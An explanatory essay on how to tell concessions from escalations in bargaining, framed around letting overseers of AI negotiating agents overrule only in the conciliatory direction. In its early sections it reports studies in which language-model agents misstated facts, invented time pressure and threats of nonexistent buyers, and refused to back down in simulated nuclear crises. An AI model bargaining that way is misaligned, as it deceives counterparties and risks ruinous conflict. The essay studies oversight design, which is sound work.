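# Which bargaining moves count as escalation and which as concession

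## What would an override limited to concessions need to know?

Some bargaining moves are easy to classify. A seller who cuts the price makes a concession, and a union that threatens a longer strike escalates. Others are harder to place, such as taking back an offer or leaving the table. The distinction matters in practice because firms now bargain through AI agents, which are programs that act on someone's behalf with little supervision. The people who oversee such an agent may want a way to overrule it. One possible design is a *concession-only override*, which lets the overseers make the agent's bargaining position more conciliatory but never more hostile. This design requires a way to tell concessions from escalations.

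Agents of this kind are already in use. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining by large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots), cites Walmart, which uses agents from the firm Pactum to negotiate minor contracts with thousands of suppliers. In Project Deal, a demonstration by the AI company Anthropic, agents traded employees' real belongings without human involvement in the individual trades. The more capable agents sold at higher prices and bought at lower prices than the weaker ones. Commercial purchasing systems usually include safeguards, such as requiring a person to approve a contract before it takes effect.

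Sign-off lets the owner veto deals, which protects against an agent that gives away too much, so it works in the opposite direction from a concession-only override. Human involvement also doesn't by itself make agents gentler. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, compared negotiations in which the agent could consult a user, and needed the user's consent to close, with otherwise identical negotiations in which it had only written instructions. A language model played the user. Over 11,200 runs with eight models and seven games, parties with a user earned 13.7% more on average, and their agents opened with more aggressive offers overall, though in one game the openings became milder. The share of agents that misbehaved towards the other side, such as by misstating facts or inventing time pressure, roughly doubled.

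### Why limit the override to concessions

The wish to overrule an AI agent comes from work on *corrigibility*, the property of remaining open to correction, shutdown or modification by people. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) restates the standard list of requirements. The first two are that the agent shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button and that it does not stop people from pressing it. The worry behind the list is that an agent with a badly specified goal may resist shutdown because shutdown would interfere with that goal.

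In bargaining, the worry is that the agent may be about to carry out a threat that ruins both sides. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Over 329 turns, no model chose accommodation or withdrawal, even under acute pressure; at most, they reduced the level of violence. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. Newer models have since replaced all three, and a war game without real losses is a weak guide to conduct in a real crisis. Still, overseers of an agent that behaved this way would have good reason to want a way to make it back down.

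A threat works only if the other side believes it, and they have little reason to believe a threat that somebody can easily call off. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) illustrates this with a house sale. A buyer values a house at $20,000 and would like to pay $16,000, but the seller knows the buyer would pay more. The buyer therefore makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller must take $16,000 or lose the sale. By giving up his freedom to concede, the buyer has gained $4,000. Schelling noted that an agent can do the same job as the bet, provided the agent's instructions are hard or impossible to change and the other side can see that they are.

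In a research agenda on conflict between AI systems, the Effective Altruism Foundation uses game theory to consider a single encounter in which the target of a threat has already refused to give in. Carrying out the threat would then only leave the threatener worse off, so a rational threatener would not do it, and a rational target knows this in advance. The threat becomes credible if the threatener has removed the option of backing down or attached a heavy penalty to it. An override restores the option of backing down, so if B knows that A's overseers can cancel A's threats, B can refuse and wait for them to step in.

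Some experimental evidence suggests that people do reason this way. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, asked 800 British adults to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and was threatening nuclear use if NATO struck back. Some read that Vladimir Putin would make the final decision, others that a computer would. The second group put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher. For a second survey, of about 1,060 people, the researchers dropped the statement that the computer had the final say, because the designers of a real system might well build in an override. The computer still made the threat more credible, so the mere possibility of an override did not remove the effect. According to an earlier version of the study, *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), the effect on willingness to back down pointed the same way in that survey but was no longer statistically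 significant. However, nobody told these respondents that an override existed, and a hypothetical crisis in a survey is very different from a negotiation.

Complete firmness is dangerous too. Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020) describes *commitment races*, in which each side hurries to bind itself first, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out the window. If both drivers do it, they crash. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives a version in which two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either learns that the other has, and the two demands cannot both be met.

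A concession-only override is a compromise between these dangers. Overseers could cancel the agent's threats, but they could not withdraw its offers and promises or add a threat in a moment of anger. This would weaken the agent's threats without weakening its offers or promises. If overseers could cancel anything, the other side could trust the agent's promises only as far as it trusted the overseers, which would spoil many useful agreements along with the harmful threats. The research literature does not seem to contain a worked-out rule of this kind, so the case for it is an untested inference from work on commitment and corrigibility.

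Some alternatives to a concession-only override avoid its main difficulty, which is that overseers must assess the bargaining position every time they use it. They have to compare what the agent is currently doing with what they want it to do, and establish that the second is more conciliatory. One alternative is the *surrogate goal*. Designers give an agent an additional goal that does not matter to the designers, in the hope that anyone who wants to threaten the agent will threaten that goal instead, so that a threat carried out does no real harm. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) lists as one advantage that nobody has to assess the underlying bargaining position. The Center on Long-Term Risk favours a wider family of such methods partly because they leave each side's bargaining power unchanged.

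### The terms of a negotiation

An *offer* is a set of terms that a party declares itself ready to accept, such as a landlord's offer to rent out a flat for 900 euros a month. A *demand* is what a party claims for itself, such as a tenant's insistence on paying no more than 800. When the parties are dividing a fixed amount, an offer is also a demand, since whoever offers 40 out of 100 demands 60. An *outside option* is what a party gets by leaving the talks, which for the tenant may be a smaller flat across town. Negotiators have a motive to exaggerate their outside options. One of the agents that Pan and colleagues observed threatened to turn to other buyers in a game that had none.

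Threats and promises both need a *baseline*, the situation against which one judges whether a move harms or helps. A *threat* is a conditional commitment to make the other side worse off than the baseline, and a *promise* is a conditional commitment to make it better off. If the baseline is the tenant's life had she never met this landlord, he makes a threat when he vows that, unless she signs, he will tell every landlord in town that she does not pay her rent. Saying that he will otherwise let the flat to someone else is not a threat, because she ends up where she would have been anyway. If he commits to repainting the kitchen once she has signed, he is making a promise, and she has to trust him to keep it because she will already have done her part. Schelling's usage is narrower, since the threats that interested him are threats of acts that the threatener would have no incentive to perform.

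The model in DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* has fewer parts. Each agent reports its demands or offers and a policy for what it will do if the talks fail, which may be to leave the resource alone or to start a conflict. DiGiovanni calls both of these outside options, but it helps to separate them when judging an override, because an attack puts the other side in a very different situation than a withdrawal does. A bargainer's *standing position* is everything it currently offers, threatens and promises. A *move* is any change to that position, including ending the talks.

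Calling one position more conciliatory than another puts positions in an order, and orders come in two main kinds. A *total order* ranks every pair of different things. Sums of money are totally ordered, since one of any two different rents is always higher. A *partial order* may leave some pairs unranked. Like a total order, it is consistent, so if X ranks above Y and Y above Z, then X ranks above Z, and no two things rank above each other. Suppose the tenant cares only about rent and size, and has not decided how much rent an extra room is worth. A flat that is both cheaper and larger than another ranks above it. A flat that is cheaper but smaller is *incomparable* with the other, meaning that neither ranks above the other. This differs from a tie, because any small reduction in the rent of one flat would break a tie in its favour, but would leave two incomparable flats as hard to rank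 as before.

### A quarrel over water

Two AI agents, A and B, bargain on behalf of neighbouring districts over 100 units of water. A offers B 40 units and would keep 60. If B refuses, A will close a canal, which would hurt both districts, but B's more. Without a deal or a closure, each district has 25 units from its own wells.

| Outcome | Water for A | Water for B |
|---|---|---|
| B accepts the offer | 60 | 40 |
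| B refuses and A closes the canal | 15 | 5 |
| No deal, and the canal stays open | 25 | 25 |

Once B has refused, closing the canal would leave A with 15 units, while leaving it open would give A 25. If A's overseers hold an override, they would have good reason to cancel the closure. B would accept any share above 5 units if it believed the threat, but would turn down anything below 25 if it expected the overseers to cancel. A credible threat could therefore raise A's share by up to 20 units, even though A hopes never to carry it out.

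A has made a second threat. A stream worth 20 units supplies a village, C, which takes no part in the talks. B could gain 10 units by diverting the stream, and A has announced that it will close the canal if B does so. This is a *protective threat*, a threat meant to keep the other side from harming a third party.

### A first test

As long as B leaves the stream alone, two numbers describe A's standing position from B's side: what B gets if it accepts (a) and what B gets if it refuses (r). At the start, (a, r) is (40, 5). A simple way to compare two positions is the *reply-by-reply test*. Under this test, a move by A is a concession if B is no worse off whichever reply it gives and better off for at least one. In symbols, a move from (a, r) to (a′, r′) is a concession if a′ ≥ a and r′ ≥ r and the two pairs differ. A move is an escalation if B is no better off for either reply and worse off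 for at least one. If one number rises while the other falls, the move is neither, so the test produces only a partial order.

Two moves easily pass as concessions. If A raises its offer from 40 to 50 and keeps its threat to close the canal if B refuses, the position changes from (40, 5) to (50, 5), so B gets 10 more by accepting and no less by refusing. If A instead keeps the offer at 40 and drops the threat, the position becomes (40, 25), so B gets 20 more by refusing and no less by accepting. The second move shows why the test has to look at every reply. B does best by accepting in both (40, 5) and (40, 25), and gets 40 either way, so a test that compared only B's best replies would show no change when A withdrew its threat.

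The test also separates a concession from a sacrifice, because it compares only B's payoffs. Dropping the canal threat weakens A's bargaining position somewhat, but if B refuses, A ends up with 25 units instead of 15. B's payoffs are what A's overseers are least likely to know exactly. Schelling observed that bargainers try to discover each other's true limits while misrepresenting their own. This hardly matters for the two moves above, since the overseers need to know only that B prefers more water to less. It matters more when a move changes several things at once and only B knows how much it values each of them.

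Five kinds of move are harder to judge, and each has a version in the quarrel over water:

- A takes back its offer of 40 before B has replied.
- A promises to keep the canal open all summer if B signs an agreement, and closes it after B has signed.
- A ends the talks and leaves the canal open, so that B loses the offer and escapes the threat at the same moment.
- A drops its threat about the stream. B is then free to gain 10 units at a cost of 20 to village C.
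- A's overseers order it to accept a deal that gives B 98 units and leaves their own district 2, less than it would have had after closing the canal.

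## What counts as a concession when both sides only exchange offers?

Most of these cases mix offers with threats, promises or an exit, but in the simplest kind of bargaining, two parties only propose terms to each other until they agree or give up. Researchers who build software negotiators have studied this setting since the 1980s and have defined a concession precisely, but their definitions differ.

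### The monotonic concession protocol

The textbook definition of a concession comes from the *monotonic concession protocol*, a set of rules under which two bargaining programs may move only towards each other. *Bilateral Negotiation* (Endriss, 2006) credits the name to a 1994 book by Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin and traces the basic ideas to the 1950s. In the version in *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* (Endriss, 2006), the parties choose from a finite list of possible deals, and each party assigns a numerical payoff to every deal. The list includes the *conflict deal*, which takes effect if the talks fail and is worth 0 to both parties. No deal is worth less than 0 to either party.

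In each round of talks, both parties make a proposal at the same time. They may open with any deal. After that, each party either repeats its last proposal or concedes, which means proposing a deal that the *other* party likes better than its previous proposal. If u_B is B's payoff, A concedes by moving from x to x′ when u_B(x′) > u_B(x). The parties agree as soon as one of them rates the other's proposal at least as highly as its own. If both do, they toss a coin between the two proposals. If neither party concedes in a round, the talks fail. The talks must end because the list of possible deals is finite and each concession moves a party's proposal further up the other side's ranking.

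A's own payoff plays no part in whether A has conceded, or in the reply-by-reply test. When two parties only exchange offers, B gets the conflict deal whenever it refuses, so r never changes and the test depends on a alone. That single number ranks all of A's proposals, though some may tie. With three or more parties, however, Endriss finds seven plausible definitions of a concession.

A one-way rule of this kind already exists in commercial software. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) describes a freight broker's negotiating system whose target price can change mid-negotiation. The offers follow a curve that sets how far the broker should have moved by each round. When the target changes, the system finds the point on the new curve that matches its last offer, moves up to the next whole round and continues from there. Because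 the curve never falls, the broker never lowers its offer, even if the new target is lower.

### Who should concede next

The protocol allows either party to concede but does not say which of them should. The economist Frederik Zeuthen proposed that each party compare what it would lose by giving in with what it would lose if the talks failed. If x_A and x_B are the current proposals, A's willingness to risk failure is

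Z_A = (u_A(x_A) − u_A(x_B)) / u_A(x_A)

and Z_B is the same with the letters swapped. The party with the lower number concedes, and if the numbers are equal, both do. The concession should be just large enough that the other party has to concede next.

The game theorist John Harsanyi gave a reason for using this ratio. Suppose A believes that B will refuse to move with probability p. If A also refuses, it gets its own proposal with probability 1 − p and nothing otherwise. Refusing is therefore worthwhile only if (1 − p) × u_A(x_A) is at least u_A(x_B), which means p must be no higher than Z_A. The ratio is the highest chance of failure that A can sensibly accept.

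In a version of the water dispute where A has not threatened to close the canal, each district has 25 units if the talks fail, and its payoff is whatever a deal adds to that. A proposes 60 units for itself and 40 for B, while B proposes 65 for itself and 35 for A.

| Proposal | A's gain | B's gain | Product of the gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's (60 for A, 40 for B) | 35 | 15 | 525 |
| B's (35 for A, 65 for B) | 10 | 40 | 400 |

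Z_A is (35 − 10)/35, or about 0.71, and Z_B is (40 − 15)/40, or about 0.63. B concedes because it has more to lose than A if the negotiation fails, relative to what each would give up by accepting the other's offer. The smallest sufficient concession is for B to ask for 60 units and leave A 40. B's proposal then mirrors A's, both ratios are about 0.57, and both parties have to concede in the next round.

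The last column gives the same answer more quickly. Algebraically, Z_A ≤ Z_B means that the product of gains from A's proposal is no larger than the product from B's. The party whose proposal has the lower product always moves, and the talks end at the deal with the highest product. Here that deal is 50 units each, with a product of 625.

The rule has a weakness at the last step. If the two ratios are equal and one more concession from either side would close the deal, each party does better if the other concedes, but if neither does, the talks fail. *Negotiation and Task Sharing Among Autonomous Agents in Cooperative Domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1989) treats this step as a game of chicken and has both parties choose at random, with calculated probabilities, whether to concede. Neither then gains by departing from the strategy, but the talks can still fail.

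People seem to bargain in roughly this way. *Confidence in bargaining processes and outcomes* (Vetschera and Dias, 2023) added a measure of how confident each negotiator is of ending up near their own proposal, and compared the resulting model with negotiations from an experiment at four universities. The model was largely compatible with the offers people made, though their agreements were more balanced than it predicted. Overseers could use a rule like Zeuthen's to judge when their agent ought to give way, but they would still need to define a concession to know which new proposals the override allows.

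### Six kinds of step

A second definition considers both sides' payoffs. *Let's dans! An analytic framework of negotiation dynamics and strategies* (Hindriks, Jonker and Tykhonov, 2011) compares each offer with the same party's previous one and sorts the change into one of six classes. It takes four of the classes from earlier work by Bosse and Jonker and adds the nice and silent steps.

| Class of step | Mover's payoff | Other side's payoff |
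|---|---|---|
| Fortunate | rises | rises |
| Selfish | rises | falls or stays the same |
| Concession | falls | rises or stays the same |
| Unfortunate | falls or stays the same | falls |
| Nice | stays the same | rises |
| Silent | stays the same | stays the same |

Every possible step falls into exactly one class. The classification conflicts with the protocol when the parties bargain over more than one thing, such as both the price and the delivery date of a pump.

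The seller offers the pump for €10,000 with delivery in four weeks. Building it costs €8,000, and each week cut from the usual six-week schedule costs another €200 in overtime. The buyer values the pump at €12,000, cannot install it before the fourth week, and loses €150 for every week of waiting after that. The current offer is therefore worth €1,600 to the seller and €2,000 to the buyer. The seller might now change it in any of these ways:

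| New offer | Change for seller | Change for buyer | Class in Hindriks and colleagues | Concession under the protocol? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €9,800, 4 weeks | −200 | +200 | concession | yes |
| €10,000, 2 weeks | −400 | 0 | concession | no |
| €9,650, 6 weeks | +50 | +50 | fortunate | yes |
| €9,600, 6 weeks | 0 | +100 | nice | yes |
| €10,100, 2 weeks | −300 | −100 | unfortunate | no |
| €10,200, 4 weeks | +200 | −200 | selfish | no |

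Faster delivery at the old price costs the seller €400 and doesn't help a buyer who has nowhere to put the pump. Hindriks and colleagues still call it a concession, because the seller can argue that it has given up some of its own resources. Under the protocol it is not one, because the buyer has no more reason to accept than before. Lowering the price to €9,650 and delaying delivery to six weeks benefits both sides, since the seller saves more in overtime than it gives up in price. Under the protocol, this is a concession, but in the six-class scheme it is a fortunate step.

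The usual view of a concession as a loss for whoever makes it works for haggling over price alone, where every euro the seller gives up goes to the buyer. It fails when there are several issues, because negotiators can give way on something that matters little to them in return for something that matters more, which is called *logrolling*. A negotiator who makes a good trade of this kind may lose nothing. A negotiator can also take a loss that benefits nobody, as when a seller works overtime on a pump that will sit unused in a yard.

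The two ways of counting agree under a condition Endriss states, that no party ever proposes a deal when another available deal would be better for one side and no worse for the other. Between deals that meet this condition, any move that makes one side worse off must make the other better off. Zlotkin and Rosenschein allowed their agents to propose only such deals, so they could state their early version of the protocol in terms of the mover's own payoff. The pump seller's opening offer does not meet the condition, since both sides prefer €9,650 and six weeks.

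For a concession-only override, the other side's gain is the better measure, because the override exists to make the agent's position less hostile to that side. A rule based only on the seller's losses would forbid the offer of €9,650 and six weeks, which leaves everyone better off. It would also approve €10,100 and two weeks, because the seller loses €300, even though the buyer is €100 worse off. Overseers could order that second change in good faith, believing that anyone would pay €100 more to have a pump two weeks sooner.

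### When each side knows only its own payoffs

Overseers find it hard to measure the other side's gain because they do not know its payoffs, but they do know their own, which explains the appeal of counting losses. In *Towards a Quantitative Concession-Based Classification Method of Negotiation Strategies*, Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker (2011) used only software agents' own payoffs to measure how far they conceded. They took the lowest payoff that an agent had asked for during the talks and scaled it so that 0 meant no movement from its favourite deal and 1 meant full surrender to its opponent's favourite. They tested agents from a 2010 competition and some standard strategies, each against one opponent that never moved and another that conceded steadily.

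The measure picked out some real differences in style. An agent that imitated its opponent's last step scored 0.42 against the conceding opponent and 0.01 against the immovable one. But a program that made random offers scored 0.97 and 1.00, which made it one of the most cooperative strategies in the study. If the program makes enough random offers, one is bound to be terrible for itself. The measure counts that offer even if the opponent would have gained nothing from it, and even if the program's next offer is greedy.

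Hindriks and colleagues write that nobody can rule out unfortunate steps when the other side's preferences are not fully known. In the well-known case they use, a city bargains with its police officers over ten issues. The two sides disagree on almost every issue, but both want to fire the police commissioner. If either side "gave way" by offering to keep him, both would be worse off. In earlier experiments, both people and a concession-making program took unfortunate steps, though people took fewer.

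Zeuthen's rule has a similar limitation. According to Vetschera and Dias, a negotiator can tell when to concede without knowing the other side's payoffs, but needs them to work out the smallest sufficient concession. Asking for this information invites lies. Zlotkin and Rosenschein imagine two postmen who can exchange letters to shorten their walks. In one example, each would walk 8 units without a deal. If both are honest, they toss a coin to decide who delivers everything, which saves each of them 4 units on average. If one hides a letter, the only efficient deal that both can accept is for the other to deliver all the declared letters. The liar then walks 2 units to deliver the hidden one and saves 6. If the postmen can instead agree on a lottery with any odds, the liar saves only 3.75 units on average, so lying no longer helps in this example.

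Overseers can still be sure of some concessions, such as a price cut with the same delivery date. They can't be sure about a lower price with later delivery, because whether it is a concession depends on how much the buyer minds waiting. Overseers therefore have only a partial order over the offers, even though the buyer can rank them all. A cautious override would allow the price cut with the same delivery date and block the one with later delivery, even when the buyer would have preferred it.

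One simple way around this is to add the new offer without withdrawing the old one. Suppose the seller will accept either €10,000 with delivery in four weeks or €9,650 with delivery in six. The buyer can still take the original terms or refuse, with the same results as before, so the extra option cannot make the buyer worse off. The overseers do not need to know which offer the buyer prefers, but they must be willing to honour both.

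### Coding the offers of language models

Researchers now classify large numbers of moves by AI negotiators, which gives some idea of how well a working override could recognise a concession. Recognising one is easiest when price is the only issue. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) ran 100 simulated house sales with each of four small OpenAI models and compared the results with existing data on human negotiators. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. People typically settled at $230,000. Two of the models typically settled at $225,000, which gave the buyer the whole gain.

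Concessions were hard to measure even when the two sides only exchanged offers. The study fits a curve to each party's offers and uses it to calculate a rigidity index, which is near 0 for steady concessions and near 1 for a short burst of movement. Elsewhere it describes the index as the share of turns in which a party refuses to concede, which is a different quantity. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.008 as the buyer, while human buyers scored 0.64, and the study suggests that the model was too compliant. Yet the model's offers centred on $225,000 and its typical deal was also $225,000, so it may hardly have moved. The formula also gives a score close to 0 when offers stay flat, so a low score can mean either steady concessions or none.

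Other studies label whole sequences of offers. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) distinguishes four styles, including an "accepter" that concedes in small steps and then accepts the other side's figure. As a seller in one example, GPT-5.4 came down from 55 to 34.9 over seven rounds and then closed at 29.72. Gemma 4 31B, the example of a balanced style, opened at 75 and made one large concession to 68, which the buyer accepted. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) uses labels such as "incremental concessions". Its label for ultimatums covers both presenting an offer as final and threatening to withdraw cooperation if the other side rejects it. An override would have to separate the two, because a threat makes refusing worse for the other side, while calling an offer final need not change what they get from any reply.

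When a deal has many terms, researchers have to estimate what the other side wants. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had language models negotiate a car sale with ten terms, from price to colour, and scored each turn twice. One score measures how far the offer moved in the direction the agent *believed* the other side preferred, according to its written reasoning. The other measures how far the agent moved towards its own priorities. Scoring these separately avoids assuming that a concession must be a loss for the side making it.

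The concession score has two weaknesses as a test for an override. It depends on the agent's beliefs, so a mistaken agent can earn credit for a step that the other side dislikes. It also counts steps towards the other side without subtracting steps away from it. In the pump sale, a change to €9,900 and six weeks would earn credit for the price cut and lose none for the delay, even though the buyer would be €200 worse off.

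The agents in this experiment had mostly good beliefs but used them poorly. The researchers ran 100 negotiations for each combination of who knew what. When only the seller had a ranked list of the buyer's priorities, the buyer did better and the seller did worse than when neither side had a list. When agents had to name something to give and something to ask for before each offer, individual turns looked more strategic, but the final deals were no more efficient.

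Messages can contain more than offers. *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026) codes a message as a threat when an agent signals that it will worsen the other's bargaining situation unless the other changes course. The paper's example is "Lower your claim, or we will raise ours further." This message doesn't change the current offer, so software that tracked only the numbers would record no change. Mentioning that the talks may fail counts as a threat only if the agent uses that possibility as leverage.

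*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025), a study of a strategy board game, codes messages with a list of questions about each statement, such as whether the sender gives reasons for a move or offers reassurance. Two coders may answer these questions differently. Researchers often measure their agreement with *kappa*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

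Kappa can be low when a label is rare, even if the coders almost always agree. Suppose two coders each find 20 threats in 1,000 messages, but only 10 are the same. They agree on 98% of the messages, yet kappa is only about 0.49, because two coders who almost always answer "no" would agree on 96% by chance. For research on how often negotiators use each tactic, the 98% may be the fairer number. But an override depends on the rare messages, and the coders agree on only 10 of the 30 messages that at least one of them marks as a threat.

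## Can hostile moves be ranked on one scale?

An override also requires comparing hostile acts, which can't be measured in a common unit as pump prices can. Suppose A's overseers want to replace its threat to close the canal with a threat to stop buying B's grain. This is a concession only if the boycott is less hostile than the closure. If every hostile act could be ranked on a single scale, the overseers could look up both threats and check that the new one ranked lower. Strategists and political scientists have built scales like this since the 1960s, and AI researchers now use them to judge how aggressively language models behave.

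### Kahn's ladder

The best-known scale is the 44-rung *escalation ladder* that Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, published in *On Escalation* (1965). As Payne describes it, the ladder presents conflict as movement along a continuum from diplomatic protest to all-out nuclear war, with recognisable thresholds. The decisive one is the *firebreak* between conventional and nuclear weapons.

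Kahn's claims for the ladder were fairly modest. The book's subtitle is *Metaphors and Scenarios*, and Payne calls the ladder a conceptual tool for thinking about crises before they happen. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) summarises Kahn's view of escalation as a contest in taking risks, in which each side holds back for fear that the other will overreact. On this view, the danger of an act depends on both the damage it does and what the other side may do next.

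The usual objection to a single scale is that cyberattacks, attacks on satellites and economic pressure have no agreed place on it. In *Exploring Multilayer Network Models to Build a Scientific Basis for Integrated Deterrence*, Wallace, Boggs and colleagues (2025) of Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, warn that conflicts spreading from one domain to another may not follow known patterns. They cite the strategists Tim Sweijs and Samo Zilincik, who argue that each domain has its own logic of escalation, and Rebecca Hersman, who prefers the image of "wormholes" to that of a ladder. The strategist King Mallory advises leaders to choose reversible acts that do not escalate. Wallace and colleagues object that he doesn't explain how to identify such acts, and people overseeing a bargaining agent face the same problem.

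Payne's version of the ladder shows how hard it is to rank hostile moves on one scale. It has 30 steps, scored from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war. No step covers cyberattacks or attacks on satellites. Comprehensive sanctions score 30 and large military exercises score 40, although sanctions that cut a country off from world finance can hurt far more people than an exercise.

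Purely military acts can be hard to rank too. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, a no-fly zone became a popular idea in the United States. According to The Strategy Bridge's *Reconstructing the Ladder*, supporters presented it as a low-risk humanitarian mission, but NATO leaders rejected it because they thought this underestimated how hard it would be to control escalation.

### What a scale might measure

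People who disagree about an act's rung may simply be measuring different things. A scale can rank acts by the harm they do, by the risk of what follows, or by how hostile the other side takes them to be. The three measures often agree, since an act that kills people is usually also dangerous and unmistakably hostile. Secret acts can pull them apart. Suppose A is considering three acts against B, with invented figures:

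| Act by A | Water B loses | Chance that B retaliates | How B takes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden cyberattack that stops B's pumps for a day | 5 units | 20% | as a breakdown, unless B traces it |
| Armed guards at the canal gate | none | 40% | as preparation to seize the canal |
| Announced closure of the canal for a day | 2 units | 10% | as hostile but limited |

The cyberattack ranks first for harm, second for risk and last for how hostile it looks to B. If A's overseers made the agent post guards instead, B would keep its water but would be twice as likely to retaliate.

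The reply-by-reply test measures harm, because it compares only what B ends up with after each reply. Whether overseers should also consider the other two measures depends on the purpose of an override. If the aim is to prevent a ruinous conflict, the risk of what follows matters at least as much as the immediate loss of water.

### Asking experts

In *Evaluating Escalation*, Lin-Greenberg (2023) surveyed foreign-policy experts from several countries to build a fuller escalation ladder that includes new kinds of force. He characterised each act by its means, particularly how physically present and visible it is, and the more present and visible acts ranked higher. By this logic, a hidden cyberattack belongs near the bottom and an invasion by ground troops near the top, with drone strikes probably in between. Lin-Greenberg concludes that the widely used datasets of military disputes need more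 precise categories.

This answers part of the objection to Kahn, since it puts old and new means of force on the same ladder. But presence and visibility reflect how an act looks more than how much harm it does. In the water dispute, posting guards is the most present and visible of the three acts, but it takes no water from anybody.

Visibility is also partly a choice. Sukin and Hedgecock (2026), in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, describe the general view that states hide who did what to limit their accountability. If an override used visibility as its measure, overseers could replace an announced closure of the canal with secret sabotage and call it a concession.

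Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, gave up on a single ranking. In *Understanding Escalation*, which they completed in 2023, Mazarr, Massicot and colleagues (2025) call escalatory risk a "nonlinear, perceptual, and subjective issue that cannot be reduced to a single number". They reviewed theories of escalation, new technologies and Chinese and Russian thinking. They also studied six historical cases, from the Suez crisis to Operation Burnt Frost, in which the United States shot down one of its own failing satellites in 2008. In place of a score they offer 15 questions about a proposed act, in five groups:

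| Group | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Geopolitical context | 5 | Is the rival already in a crisis or conflict? |
| How severe a threat the rival perceives | 4 | Does the act threaten the rival's leadership or command systems? |
| The rival's interests | 2 | Would it kill or injure people on the rival's side? |
| Room for a settlement | 3 | Does it imply that the United States is less willing to compromise? |
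| Knock-on effects | 1 | Would it destabilise the nuclear balance? |

Most of these questions are about the rival's circumstances and beliefs, so the same act can be low-risk in a quiet year and high-risk in a crisis. One question is whether the act goes beyond a proportional reply to what the other side has just done. The answer depends on the history of the quarrel, much as whether something counts as a threat or a promise can depend on what people expected.

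The researchers still use some arithmetic, giving extra weight to the factors that seemed most decisive. They say the result is an aid to judgement and does not generate predictions. That is reasonable for an army planning staff with time to argue over each answer. Overseers who must decide within minutes whether to cancel an agent's threat would find it much harder to use, and many of the answers depend on B's perceptions, which they can only guess.

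### A number for every event

Some political scientists need a single number anyway. They build datasets from news reports, recording who did what to whom, and want to chart whether relations between two countries are getting better or worse. An early coding scheme for such reports was the World Event/Interaction Survey, or WEIS. Goldstein (1992), in *A Conflict-Cooperation Scale for WEIS Events Data*, asked a small panel of international relations faculty to help turn its categories into a scale. The full list, *Goldstein Scale for WEIS Data*, includes many ordinary bargaining moves:

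| Event | Value |
|---|---|
| Military attack | −10.0 |
| Threat of a specified use of force | −7.0 |
| Ultimatum with a time limit | −6.9 |
| Walking out | −5.2 |
| Turning down a proposal | −4.0 |
| Halting negotiations | −3.8 |
| Surrendering, or yielding a position | +0.6 |
| Meeting | +1.0 |
| Offering a proposal | +1.5 |
| Suspending sanctions or calling a truce | +2.9 |
| Making a substantive agreement | +6.5 |
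| Giving military aid | +8.3 |

Much of this looks sensible, but the scale measures how friendly relations are, not how much a party has conceded. Surrender is about as large a concession as anyone can make, yet it ranks below holding a meeting. Military aid has the highest value because it is friendly to the country that receives it, even if that country uses the weapons against its neighbours.

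Adding the scores together can also hide a hostile move. One military attack (−10.0), one delivery of military aid (+8.3) and one official visit (+1.9) add up to +0.2, a slightly friendly month. This may be tolerable in a chart covering decades, but it would be a serious fault in an override, because an agent's overseers could offset a new threat with enough small courtesies.

The evidence on whether raters agree about such values is thin and not very encouraging. When a newer coding scheme called CAMEO replaced WEIS in many projects, the political scientist Philip Schrodt adapted Goldstein's values to it. In *Draft 0.5B1 of a CAMEO scale* (2007), he says that he worked, like the makers of the original, "in an ad hoc manner on a slow afternoon with a deadline approaching". He matched the categories the two schemes shared, filled in the rest, and moved some extreme values to make room for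 new categories. Asked why he had not surveyed a large and varied group of experts, he replied that another project had tried this about five years earlier and the estimates never converged.

Schrodt added that small changes to the values made little difference in his tests. This is reassuring for researchers who combine thousands of events, since many errors in individual values will cancel out. An override rests on a judgment about a single move, so its errors do not cancel in the same way.

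Later researchers tried to give the CAMEO values a better basis. *Scaling CAMEO* reports ratings of the categories by 158 students at two universities, and also tests whether conflict and cooperation lie on a single continuum. The students' ratings are an improvement on values one person assigned in an afternoon, though students and governments may have different ideas of what counts as hostile.

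The same kind of act can also get very different values in different versions of the scale. Yielding a position scores 0.6 on the original scale. *An Ordinal Latent Variable Model of Conflict Intensity* (Stoehr, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) reproduces a CAMEO version in which the category "yield" scores 5.0. The two categories don't cover exactly the same acts, but an override that relied on such numbers would treat giving way as almost neutral under one version and strongly friendly under the other.

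Stoehr and colleagues mainly object that each type of act gets a single value, so a skirmish and a massacre of the same type score the same. They compared the values with casualties in about 112,000 events from 1990 to 2012. Events coded "assault" averaged 11.5 casualties and those coded "fight" averaged 9.3, although "fight" has the more hostile value. "Mass violence" has the same value as "fight", −10, but averaged 42 casualties.

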